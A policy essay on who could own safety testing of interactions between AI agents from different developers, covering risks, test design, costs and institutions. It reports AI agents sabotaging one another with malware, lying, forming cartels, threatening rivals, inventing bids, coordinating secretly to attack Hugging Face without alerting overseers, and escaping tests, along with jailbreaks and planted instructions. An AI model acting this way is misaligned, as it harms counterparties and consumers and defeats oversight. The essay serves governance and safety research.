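# Who could own the safety assessment of interactions between AI agents from different developers

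## What goes untested when AI agents from different developers meet

An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans and acts through tools to pursue a goal. Companies already use agents to write code, answer customers, process insurance claims and negotiate freight rates. As their suppliers and customers do the same, one company's agents will increasingly deal with another's. Developers test their own agents, but nobody is yet responsible for testing how agents from different developers interact, and it is not obvious who should be.

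*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that sends an AI agent to buy server hardware in an online marketplace, where it negotiates with the suppliers' own agents. The company's agent may spend up to $20,000. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days, and partway through, someone at the company notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

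Suppose the two agents come from different developers. If the buying agent's testers ran only negotiations that finish within minutes, the agent would have passed. The selling agent's testers had no reason to vary a spending limit inside the buyer's systems. A careful tester could still have caught this fault from the buyer's side alone by changing the limit mid-run. Other faults arise only when the two agents interact. Reid and colleagues point out that a field labelled "deadline" can mean different things to each side even when both agents follow the same message format. If the buyer's agent treats it as the delivery date and the seller's agent treats it as the dispatch date, the servers arrive late even though both agents work as their makers intended and pass their own tests.

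The *developer* is the company that builds the model or the agent, and the *deployer* is the organisation or person that puts it into use. In the server purchase, the buyer and the supplier are both deployers, the marketplace's owner is the *platform operator*, and each agent is the other's *counterparty*. A deployer may know little about the agent it deploys. Reid and colleagues note that specialist providers now offer agents as a service to organisations with no technical expertise.

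*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways such a meeting can go wrong, based on what the agents are after and what people want from the system. These are miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. The misread deadline is roughly of this kind, since both sides wanted the order to go through. In conflict, the agents that fail to cooperate have different goals. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic told several of its Claude agents to convert one shared codebase into different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some used self-replicating malware for sabotage.

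Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as in a market. Agents can collude without an agreement or any messages. Each seller's agent observes that rivals match any price cut and often follow a price rise, and prices settle above the competitive level. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it predates language models. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. They add that deployers usually gain from collusion while consumers pay for it. Sellers may therefore have little incentive to test for it thoroughly, since acting on the results could reduce their earnings.

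Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures:

- information that one side holds and the other lacks
- network effects, where a small change in a few agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group
- selection pressures in training and in the market
- feedback loops among systems that adapt to one another
- trouble in making credible commitments
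- goals or capabilities that appear only in the group
- security weaknesses peculiar to groups of agents

### Three tiers of governance

How much of this anyone can test depends on who controls the agents. In a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent and can inspect them all, run them together and switch them off. The system can still be unsafe. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a plain-language summary of the Gradient work, describes an experiment in which one agent invented a contact list and asked a second agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents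 took the file as proof that the original list had been corrupted and tried to recover it, although humans repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. However, an organisation that runs all the agents has everything it needs to reproduce such a failure.

*Federated governance* covers several organisations that deploy agents into a shared environment under common rules. The rules have an agreement layer, which contains the participants' promises to one another about testing, liability or disputes, and an infrastructure layer of message formats, identity systems and monitoring. The participants may write the rules together, or a mediating party such as a marketplace may set them. The server purchase belongs in this tier. No participant can see inside another's systems, but the common rules could require everyone to take part in a test.

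In *open environments* there is no central authority. An agent on the public internet cannot establish who owns its counterparties, what their purpose is, or even whether they are AI agents or people. Reid and colleagues advise deployers to treat every counterparty there as potentially hostile. A deployer can confine its agent to a narrow set of actions, or have it join others in adopting voluntary standards for identity and trust, though most of the public infrastructure for those standards is still missing.

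These distinctions depend on who deploys the agents, which may not match who developed them. A firm that runs one developer's coding agent beside another developer's help-desk agent has a cross-developer interaction under singular governance, and it can test the pair itself. Two firms that rent their agents from the same developer have no cross-developer interaction, but neither can test the whole system. They also face the added risk that a flaw in the shared model can make both agents fail together. The hardest case is when the agents have different developers and different deployers, because no single company holds both products or both sets of records.

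### The joint evaluation gap

Reid and colleagues call the result a *joint evaluation gap*, meaning that no single participant can evaluate the combined system of the organisations' agents. A deployer cannot read the instructions or settings of a counterparty's agent, or load that agent into its own test environment. Each organisation's logs and monitoring cover only its own systems, and by default nothing connects them.

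A deployer can build stand-ins for the other developers' agents, for instance by running copies of its own agent as the other side of the negotiation. Reid and colleagues consider this a legitimate but weaker fallback, because its value depends on how well the tester guesses what the real counterparties are like. The guess is likely to be worst for deceptive bargaining and collusion, where it matters most. These behaviors arise when the parties' goals really do diverge, and a copy of the deployer's agent carries the deployer's own assumptions about what the other side wants.

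For federated settings, they propose a joint test in which the participants' agents run together in one environment that approximates real use, and everyone sees the results. The agreement layer would make participation compulsory, and the infrastructure layer would supply the environment. Neither layer helps much on the open internet, where a deployer does not know in advance which other agents its own will meet. Test results there also become outdated. A booking agent that performs well in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents may compete with dozens of them for scarce slots six months later, and their strategies will have adapted by then.

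Evaluating these risks takes agents from different laboratories, but an essay from SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, found no framework that required or even enabled the laboratories to bring them together. It proposed secure, neutral environments for this testing and named the International Telecommunication Union, the international network of AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as possible coordinators. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed shared test arenas among the open problems.

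### Who tests what now

Developers do most of the testing and publish much of it in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and report how it performed. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that developers built and tested AI systems in isolation. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which also published Hammond and colleagues' work, found that little had changed by August 2026. Apart from some basic tests of multi-agent capability in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, he found only one multi-agent evaluation in system cards, Vending-Bench Arena.

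Vending-Bench Arena is a simulation in which models run competing vending-machine businesses. It can put rival developers' models into the same market, which makes it a kind of cross-developer test. Claude models in the Arena lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced this conduct to business-specific training and to training meant to make the model resistant to hostile agents, and that it disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the later Opus 5 set a record in the vending simulation while inventing supplier bids and breaking truces. Testing a model on its own could not have revealed the broken truces, because a truce requires two parties. However, the market and the money are simulated, and nobody has shown how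 far conduct there predicts conduct in a real market.

Anderson's count covers the August system cards, and developers replace models quickly. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, describes agentic safety tests of how the model behaves in coding and computer-use settings, how well it resists malicious instructions planted in what it reads, and how effectively it could run a simulated influence campaign. These tests cover one model and its tools. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists further flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released that November, so the August count may already need revising.

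Deployers also test their agents, but mostly for interactions with humans. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that most public-facing agents had narrow tasks and strict guardrails, and that organisations rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. But consumers' own agents have begun to use customer-service systems. A company can offer a separate channel for agents but cannot make them use it, so a service tested on people may end up serving agents.

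Outside evaluators will not close the gap under the arrangements developers have promised so far. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers take in embedded third-party evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported that month in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*. Evaluators embedded at each company could learn a great deal about its internal groups of agents. But a negotiation between an Anthropic agent and an OpenAI agent would fall outside both assignments, unless somebody gave the evaluators a common environment and permission to use it.

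### What has gone wrong so far

The best-known failure among interacting agents happened in July 2026, when OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working separately on a very hard cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, roughly 1,200 of them found one another through a hidden message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators found no agent that alerted OpenAI. A team from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days reconstructing a narrow slice of the events. The team used OpenAI's own records, so it presumably worked at the company's invitation.

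The incident is good evidence that a group of agents can do things its makers did not expect from the individual members, and Anderson argues from it that a group can lack safety properties that each member has. But all of those agents were OpenAI's, so the incident is not evidence about failures between agents from different developers. The other two incidents in his review also involved only one developer's agents. In one, a hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces for Claude sub-agents. In the other, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. These cases were probably easier to investigate than failures between developers would be, since a single developer could gather what its own agents had written.

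Anderson's review includes no serious incident between agents from different developers, and none seems to be publicly documented. The closest case Reid and colleagues describe is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents belonging to many different owners, where researchers counted 506 attempts within 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow. One actor posted 60 duplicates. This looks more like ordinary opportunistic attacks than an accident between two companies' products.

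The lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence of safety. Few agents from different developers deal with each other in live use yet. The software firm Pactum, for example, has agents that negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, but the suppliers still answer through people. Public incident databases also include failures only after they become public, and companies have reputational reasons not to disclose the ones they find themselves. For now, the case for testing across developers rests on simulations, on experience with older pricing and trading software, and on the argument that two agents that work well separately may still fail together. The case is reasonable, but nobody can yet estimate how often the harm would occur or how much it would cost.

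### Five candidates

Reid and colleagues map who is in a position to act on each risk, but they make no policy recommendations and leave open who should own the assessment. The owner would be responsible for ensuring that someone carries out the assessment and acts on the results, whether or not the owner runs every test. This requires more than coordination. The owner needs access to the agents, their settings and the logs from every side, as well as the authority to compel participation, disclosure and repair, and to suspend an agent if necessary. The owner also must not be worse off for finding or reporting failures.

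Five kinds of body come into question:

- **Government AI safety institutes** already test developers' most capable models and could bring several developers' agents into one environment.
- **Platform operators** run the places where agents meet, and can see both sides of a deal and exclude an agent that misbehaves.
- **Standards bodies** write the criteria for an adequate test, against which outside auditors can then check a product or a company.
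- **Insurers** that cover losses from agents' dealings have money at stake, and so a reason to ask for evidence of testing before they sell a policy.
- **Regulators modelled on those of financial markets** would borrow from long experience with many firms' trading algorithms acting on one another, including in the Flash Crash of 2010.

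## What a joint test requires from its owner

For the server purchase, a joint test would mean a copy of the marketplace in which the buying agent and the suppliers' agents negotiate many times under varied conditions. The work has seven steps:

1. Choose a scenario and the mix of agents.
2. Obtain fixed versions of the agents, with the settings they have in live use.
3. Run them in a shared environment with no route to the outside world.
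4. Record every side and judge the outcome.
5. Swap one agent at a time to locate the cause of a failure.
6. Assign the repair.
7. Retest at each release and monitor live use.

Most of what these steps need belongs to somebody other than the owner.

### Choosing and obtaining the agents

The scenario determines which failures a test can find. For example, the unauthorised purchase shows up only if the spending limit changes mid-run. Reid and colleagues also suggest injecting faults, such as late replies, malformed messages or an agent that drops out, to see whether the group contains the damage or spreads it. To pick realistic scenarios, the owner needs data on which agents meet, how often and over what. Marketplaces and deployers hold most of that data. The owner also needs the authority to include scenarios that participants would rather skip. Sellers whose agents profit from high prices,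 for instance, are unlikely to propose a test for tacit collusion.

Next the owner has to obtain the agents, and a model's name does not identify an agent precisely enough. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position* how much a model's abilities depend on the tools and software around it and on the computing power it uses while working. They cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The owner therefore needs the agent's instructions, tools, permissions, memory and computing budget as well as the model. The developer holds some of these and the deployer holds the rest.

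Neither developer has much reason to hand over its agent and the agent's instructions. A seller's instructions may include the lowest price it will accept, which its customers would want to know. A developer could keep the agent on its own servers and let the test environment connect to it, but then the owner has to trust that this is the agent customers get and that nobody changes it between runs. A developer that knows a test is coming may be tempted to submit a more cautious version. So the owner needs the authority to demand the live configuration and check it, and a good enough record of keeping secrets that companies do not fight every request. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), limits on access and transparency often weaken safety testing in general.

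### Running and judging the test

A test can itself cause harm. The July attack on Hugging Face, for example, began in a test. Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that an agent that fails at its task may plan again, try another tool or recruit another agent. A simulated environment therefore offers little protection if the agent finds a way out of it.

Lu, who works at the Australian research agency CSIRO, proposes two boundaries. Inside the inner one, evaluators may relax some safeguards to see what the agents do. The outer one stays in force throughout. Monitoring takes place between the two, where the agents can't tamper with it or learn its results. Switching off the agents is not enough to stop a test, because they may have delegated work, scheduled tasks or set a program to start when they stop responding. An independent check then has to confirm that everything has stopped.

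This design is harder to apply to a joint test because, if an agent runs on its developer's servers, part of it is outside the boundary. The owner therefore needs the right to cut the connection and to make the developer stop anything the agent has left running. Someone must also be responsible for any harm to outsiders. If that is the owner, it has a reason to run milder tests than live use calls for.

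The owner can record every message in its own environment, but the agents' reasoning and tool calls may stay on the developers' servers. Those records matter most in cases of tacit collusion, because the sellers' agents may exchange no messages. Reid and colleagues propose that each participant cryptographically sign the records of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the participant to one account of events, though it does not prove that the account is true.

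A few lines of code can check whether a purchase exceeded its limit, but deciding whether a seller's agent bargained deceptively takes judgement. With thousands of runs, the owner will probably have to use an AI model as the judge. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends comparing such judges with human auditors and deliberately trying to mislead the judges. Reid and colleagues warn that a judge may make the same errors as the agents it grades. In a cross-developer test, one of the companies under test may also have built the judge, so the owner would do well to use several judges. The owner needs the final say on what counts as a failure, and its income should not depend on the verdict.

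### Finding the cause

When agents fail together, the owner can replace one of them with another developer's agent, keep everything else the same and repeat the runs. If a buying agent fails with one supplier's agent but works with six others, that supplier's agent is most likely the cause.

But a single swap can mislead. In the misread deadline example, the buyer's agent takes the deadline to mean delivery, while the seller's agent takes it to mean dispatch. Replacing the seller's agent with one that also means delivery removes the failure, so the original seller's agent seems to be at fault. Replacing the buyer's agent with one that means dispatch also removes the failure, so the original buyer's agent seems to be at fault. Only the two results together show that the fault lies in the combination.

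*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input and still form an unsafe pair. An owner therefore cannot replace the joint test with a safety certificate for each agent.

Swaps need a supply of substitute agents, but a developer gains nothing by lending one to help determine whether a rival's agent caused a failure. The owner probably has to require every developer to lend. When a failure is rare, it also takes many more runs to tell whether a swap has removed it or it just hasn't happened again yet. Some harms have no decisive step to find. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, in which many individually reasonable actions combine to cause the harm, and they conclude that the harm can be attributed only to the participating agents together.

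### Who has to change?

In the deadline case, each agent met its own specification. Either developer could fix the problem, so each would like the other to do it. Which one does so also affects everyone else, because if the buyer's agent starts to take the field to mean dispatch, it will work with this seller but fail with every seller that uses it to mean delivery.

The simplest solution is to settle the convention in advance. Reid and colleagues propose that the shared rules define terms such as "delivery" and "place order", and that participants assign accountability to particular roles before anything goes wrong. An agent that departs from the definition then has to change. Alternatively, the marketplace could change while the agents stay the same. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents restate the terms in a structured form before they commit, so that people or software could notice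 the mismatch.

Tacit collusion is harder to repair because each seller's agent responded sensibly to its rivals' prices, so there is no misunderstanding to clear up. If only one seller changes its agent, it may lose money to the others, so an order to change has to bind all of them at once. The owner also needs the power to suspend agents until their developers or deployers have made the repair, because otherwise it can only publish its finding.

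### Retesting and monitoring

Repairs and ordinary releases both produce a new version of the agent, which can make earlier results out of date. The owner needs notice of both, and of settings changes that deployers would otherwise make without telling anyone. It also needs the authority to hold an agent back until the retest is complete, which developers will resist because delay costs them sales.

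A gradual release would reduce the conflict. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting in simulation and increasing exposure in stages as evidence accumulates. This advice was meant for systems under one organisation's control, but a marketplace could do something similar by limiting a new agent to small trades at first.

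Live monitoring has to catch what the tests miss. In the later report, Reid and colleagues describe a marketplace that watches for matching price rises. It suspends the agents involved through a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts activity when it passes a measured limit. This requires continuous data from every party and an owner willing to interrupt business that may be earning it fees.

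### How many runs are enough

Suppose eight developers each have three versions of an agent in live use. There are 28 ways to choose two developers and nine ways to combine their versions, which gives 252 cross-developer pairs. There are 56 ways to choose three developers and 27 ways to combine their versions, which gives 1,512 triples. A new version from one developer needs 21 new pair tests, one for each of the three versions from each of the other seven developers.

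The owner needs to run each pair more than once, because agents can behave differently even from the same starting point. If a pair fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. So after *n* runs without a failure, the owner can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 at that confidence takes about 3,000 clean runs per pair. One failure in those 3,000 runs raises the upper bound to about 1 in 630.

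| Combinations, for one scenario | Number | Clean runs needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| All cross-developer pairs | 252 | 756,000 |
| All triples from three developers | 1,512 | 4,536,000 |
| New pairs after one release | 21 | 63,000 |
| New triples after one release | 189 | 567,000 |

Nor is 1 in 1,000 a strict standard. At that rate, a marketplace with 100,000 negotiations a day would have about 100 failures daily.

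If a run cost $5, a price invented for illustration, and each of the eight developers released a new version every three months, the year's 32 releases would need about 2 million pair runs, or $10 million, for a single scenario. A ninth developer would have to test its one version against all 24 existing versions, at $360,000 per scenario. Large developers and governments could afford this, but a start-up facing a dozen scenarios might stay out of the market. Lu suggests that organisations share test infrastructure, and the evidence that its controls work, so that they don't start each evaluation from scratch. Sharing would lower the cost of each run but not the number of runs.

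Most owners would have to sample. If the owner draws 3,000 runs in proportion to live traffic and all are clean, it can bound the average failure rate across the market. But 3,000 runs spread evenly over 252 pairs is about 12 per pair, and even if all 12 were clean, a pair could still fail more than one time in five. It makes sense to concentrate on combinations with heavy traffic or large sums at stake, and to keep some runs for deliberate attacks. Attacks can find failures faster, but they don't measure how often failures happen in ordinary use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists multi-agent systems as a particularly difficult case for this kind of testing.

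The 3/*n* rule also assumes that every run starts afresh. Collusion may take many price changes to develop, so a single run might have to cover months of simulated trading. Tests with few agents also miss whatever appears only in large groups. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) separates risks among two to five agents from risks among dozens or hundreds, where the pattern of interaction can degrade the results. For larger groups, it proposes measures such as the time an error takes to reach half the agents. An owner could apply these measures to a sample of large mixed populations but could never test every possible mix.

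### Testing against reference agents

Testing every pair may be unnecessary. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, propose that a regulator publish a set of reference agents, called the seed, and that each developer test its own agent against the seed alone. With five reference agents, a new version of an agent would need five pair tests however many developers there were, and no developer would have to show its agent to a competitor.

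Two agents can each be safe with the seed but unsafe with each other. Li and colleagues illustrate this by representing agents as points on a plane and treating a group as safe if no two points are more than a distance δ apart. With one seed point, two agents can each be δ away from it on opposite sides, which puts them 2δ apart.

They therefore set a stricter requirement, that an agent be *future-proof*, meaning safe together with the seed and any group of agents that is itself safe with the seed. With a single seed point, only that point qualifies. Adding seed points reduces the number of agents that are safe with the seed but increases the number that are future-proof, because each agent has fewer potential counterparties to be safe with. More agents can therefore be admitted with a guarantee when the seed is demanding.

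The regulator would still have to choose the seed well, and for some seeds no test against the seed alone can identify every future-proof agent. Li and colleagues apply their theory to braking vehicles and to agents finding paths through a simulated warehouse, where a collision is easy to define. It is much less clear which reference agents would represent all the ways of negotiating a price. For now the method looks more useful for narrow rules of conduct than for bargaining.

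### Who pays

If a year's testing costs $10 million and prevents $40 million of expected loss (again, invented figures), it is worth doing. But if each of the eight developers captures a tenth of the benefit, each gains only $4 million, so none will pay for the test alone. The remaining $8 million goes to deployers and consumers, who are too scattered to organise a test themselves.

If eight developers split the cost of the test equally, each pays $1.25 million and gains $4 million. Three developers could also fund it at $3.3 million each, but two could not, because each would pay $5 million. A small voluntary group is therefore possible, but each developer would gain more if others paid for the test.

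Publishing the results makes this worse. If each participant expects published failures to cost it $3 million in lost customers, its gain falls to $1 million, which is less than its $1.25 million share. The club then breaks up, although the test would still prevent $40 million of losses. Secrecy would keep the developers in, but deployers could not use the results to choose safer agents. An owner with independent funding and the power to compel participation would not have to choose between publishing the results and keeping the developers in.

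### Compulsory tests and their substitutes

Reid and colleagues propose making joint testing compulsory for organisations under shared rules, which would stop members from leaving the test to others. But the obligation may not bind developers, because a developer that only supplies agents to the members need not be a party to their agreement. The members may also be unable to hand over settings they have never seen, so they would have to secure the developer's cooperation in their supply contracts.

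Reid and colleagues want the shared testing environment to be a standing facility in which agents interact over long periods. ARIA, a British public research funder, is building something close to this. Its *Scaling Trust* programme, which has nearly £50 million in funding, includes an Arena where agents will run small businesses that trade, make payments and operate machines, while red teams earn rewards for exposing weaknesses. ARIA expects the Arena to go live in early 2027, later than the third quarter of 2026 as first planned. Anyone in the world will be able to compete for the prize money, according to ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026). The prizes should attract researchers and start-ups, but they do not oblige a large developer to enter the agent that its customers use, and a competition has no evident power to order a developer to fix its agent.

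A deployer without a shared environment can still test against simulated counterparties, which it can build without anyone's permission and make as hostile as it likes. But three thousand negotiations with simulated sellers without a failure bound the failure rate only with those sellers, and the rate with real ones could be much higher. Real counterparties may also hide their capabilities during a test. Reid and colleagues point out that one example proves that an agent has a capability, but no finite test can prove that it lacks one.

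### Questions for a prospective owner

A body that wants to own the assessment has to answer the following:

- Can it obtain the agents in live use, with their real settings, from developers and deployers that would rather refuse?
- Can it see the records from every side, and enough live traffic to choose realistic scenarios and notice when old results no longer apply?
- Can it compel companies to take part, and stop a test that threatens outsiders?
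- When every agent met its own specification, can it decide who changes, and suspend agents until they do?
- Who pays for the runs, and does the payer gain from a clean result?
- What does the owner lose if it reports a failure, and what does it lose if it misses one?

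## Government AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain announced one in November 2023, and countries including Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and the United States have similar bodies. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is probably the best placed of them to own an assessment of interactions between agents from different developers. It is well funded and has tested models from several rival companies, in some cases before release.

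### How the UK institute tests a model

No British law obliges a developer to hand over a model, so the AI Security Institute needs the company's permission for every test. Developers give it access to models before release, sometimes with more access than any customer would get. For one round of work on safeguards, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute non-public tools and details of how their safeguards worked. The institute can also disable the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure what a model can do without them.

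Staff then try to make the model misbehave. In May 2026 The Indian Express carried a New York Times report about four of them sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave dangerous instructions it had first refused. The same team got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The testers tell the company what they found, and the company tries to fix the problems and reports back.

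The institute publishes some findings and shares others only with certain companies and government agencies. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from the public. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. A joint test would need to be similarly fast, because developers replace their models every few months.

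The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At the invented price of $5 a run, testing agents from eight developers in pairs for a year would cost $10 million per scenario, about a ninth of the institute's annual budget. The institute could pay for a few scenarios only by giving up much of its present work.

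The institute cannot order a company to fix a model, and a company that disagrees with a finding can release the model anyway. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. It lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a legal right to test models and the lack of any power to halt a deployment.

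The MPs want a new law that would give powers to a separate regulator rather than to the institute. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes a regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims, delay or prohibit a deployment, and suspend a service. The institute would supply it with evidence. In the deadline example, the institute might show that the two agents read the field differently, and the regulator would then decide which developer has to change. The government has proposed less. In a later statement, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's expertise.

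A British regulator would also have to deal with developers based mostly in the United States and China. It could presumably keep a product off the British market, which would matter to a large company with British customers, but it would have much less power over a model that anyone can download and run.

### The American institute

The US body began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is part of NIST, the federal standards agency within the Commerce Department. In 2024 it signed separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center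 for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which argues for a better-funded national centre, calls the body's evaluations rigorous and says they have won the trust of industry and government.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story from November 2026. At the same invented price per run, one marketplace scenario would use up the whole budget. The centre's independence is also in doubt. It lost a director within days of hiring him in April. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has run it since. The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

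Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had become involved in the centre's work and that staff now report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

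Even if the second group is right, deployers cannot use results the centre does not share, and American policy is moving towards more secrecy. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finished in August. An executive order also sets up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Secrecy makes sense for a model's hacking skills, but there is no similar reason to classify errors such as a misread delivery date.

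Bills in both chambers of Congress would give the centre a legal basis. That might make it harder to reorganise, though the centre would still need a separate power to compel companies to take part. The British institute is part of a government department and has no legal framework of its own, so a future government could probably redirect it as easily as the centre can be reorganised now.

### The joint exercises

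The institutes also test together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and is one of the bodies that the SIPRI essay suggested to coordinate tests across laboratories. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), the network ran exercises in November 2024 and February 2025 and published the results of a third, on AI agents, in July 2025. The full report followed in January 2026.

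*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States belongs to the network but is not listed. The exercise had two strands, and the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* gives the main numbers.

| | Data leaks and fraud | Cybersecurity |
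|---|---|---|
| Leader | Singapore | United Kingdom |
| Models tested as agents | Two, one open-weight and one closed | Two, both open-source |
| Tasks | About 1,500, with about 1,200 simulated tools, in nine languages | Two public sets of hacking challenges, ten attempts per task |
| Main result | Best pass rate in any language: about 57% for one model, 35% for the other | Doubling the text limit to 5 million tokens brought almost no extra successes |
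| Problems with the test | Two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of tasks | Software faults affected 13–40% of the tasks that agents failed |

The pass rates were much lower than the roughly 99% that models reached in an earlier exercise based on conversation, but the results are not directly comparable. The models and tasks were different, and an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or by not managing to use its tools. The organisers treated the scores as secondary to learning how to test agents.

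Each agent worked alone. In the strand on leaks and fraud, it received a task and tools, worked until it finished or gave up, and left a record for the judges. The closest thing to another party was a harmful instruction planted in a file that the agent had to read. A planted instruction can reveal that an agent is careless, but not how it would deal with another agent that bargains, changes its approach after a refusal or misunderstands a reply.

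A joint test needs different methods, as one of the organisers' design choices shows. Some of the public datasets they borrowed from used a language model to simulate the tools' replies, which would have put a second model into each run. The organisers replaced it with hand-written code because the model's replies varied and they wanted to compare languages on equal terms. This was sensible for their purpose, but a test of negotiation needs to keep the varying replies because they are what it examines.

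No later exercise seems to have tested how agents interact with each other. The network met in Seoul in 2026, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a first guide to good practice and plans for more work on agents, but doesn't mention a fourth exercise. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz wrote in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (August 2025) that institutes were starting to develop methods for evaluating multi-agent interactions. No institute appears to have published a test in which agents from different developers interact.

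The AI judges in the exercise were too unreliable to measure rare failures. Suppose an institute stages 3,000 negotiations and three go wrong, a rate of one in 1,000. A judge that disagreed with people as often as the better one in the exercise would give a disputed verdict on about 690 of those runs, and people would have to read a great many transcripts to find the three failures. Reading only the runs that the judge marks as failures would not be enough, because for most languages the judges were more lenient than people. The exercise used 2025 models and deliberately awkward tasks, so newer judges may do much better, but they would have to improve enormously to measure a rate of one in 1,000.

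In a joint test, a software fault in the environment can look like a failure between two agents, and each developer would have a reason to blame the environment. The assessment's owner has to show that the task was possible before anyone will accept its findings.

### May rivals' models run together?

The best argument for an institute as owner is that it already has the access to models and the commercial independence that other candidates would struggle to get. Developers have shown the British institute unreleased models that they would never show each other. The institute sells no agents and takes no fee from a marketplace, so it has no commercial interest in which agent turns out to be at fault. In July 2026 it put seven models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, through the same cybersecurity test. Running two of them together in one test would be a fairly small technical step.

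It is not publicly known whether the UK institute is allowed to connect one developer's model to another's. The British government deals with each company separately. Its *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is voluntary and not legally binding, and does not affect any binding agreements. The government has a separate agreement with Google DeepMind, the *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*. Both are broad statements of cooperation, so the detailed terms for handling an unreleased model are presumably in contracts that neither side has published.

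The institute would be wise to assume that it needs both developers' agreement, because a joint run exposes each of them to the other. One company's unreleased model would read and answer text from its rival's. If the run failed and the institute sent both companies the full transcript, each would learn how the other's next product negotiates. The institute could instead send each company its own side of the exchange and a short description of the fault. That would work for the misread deadline, where the seller's developer needs to know only that the buyer meant the delivery date, but less well for a long negotiation that went wrong gradually.

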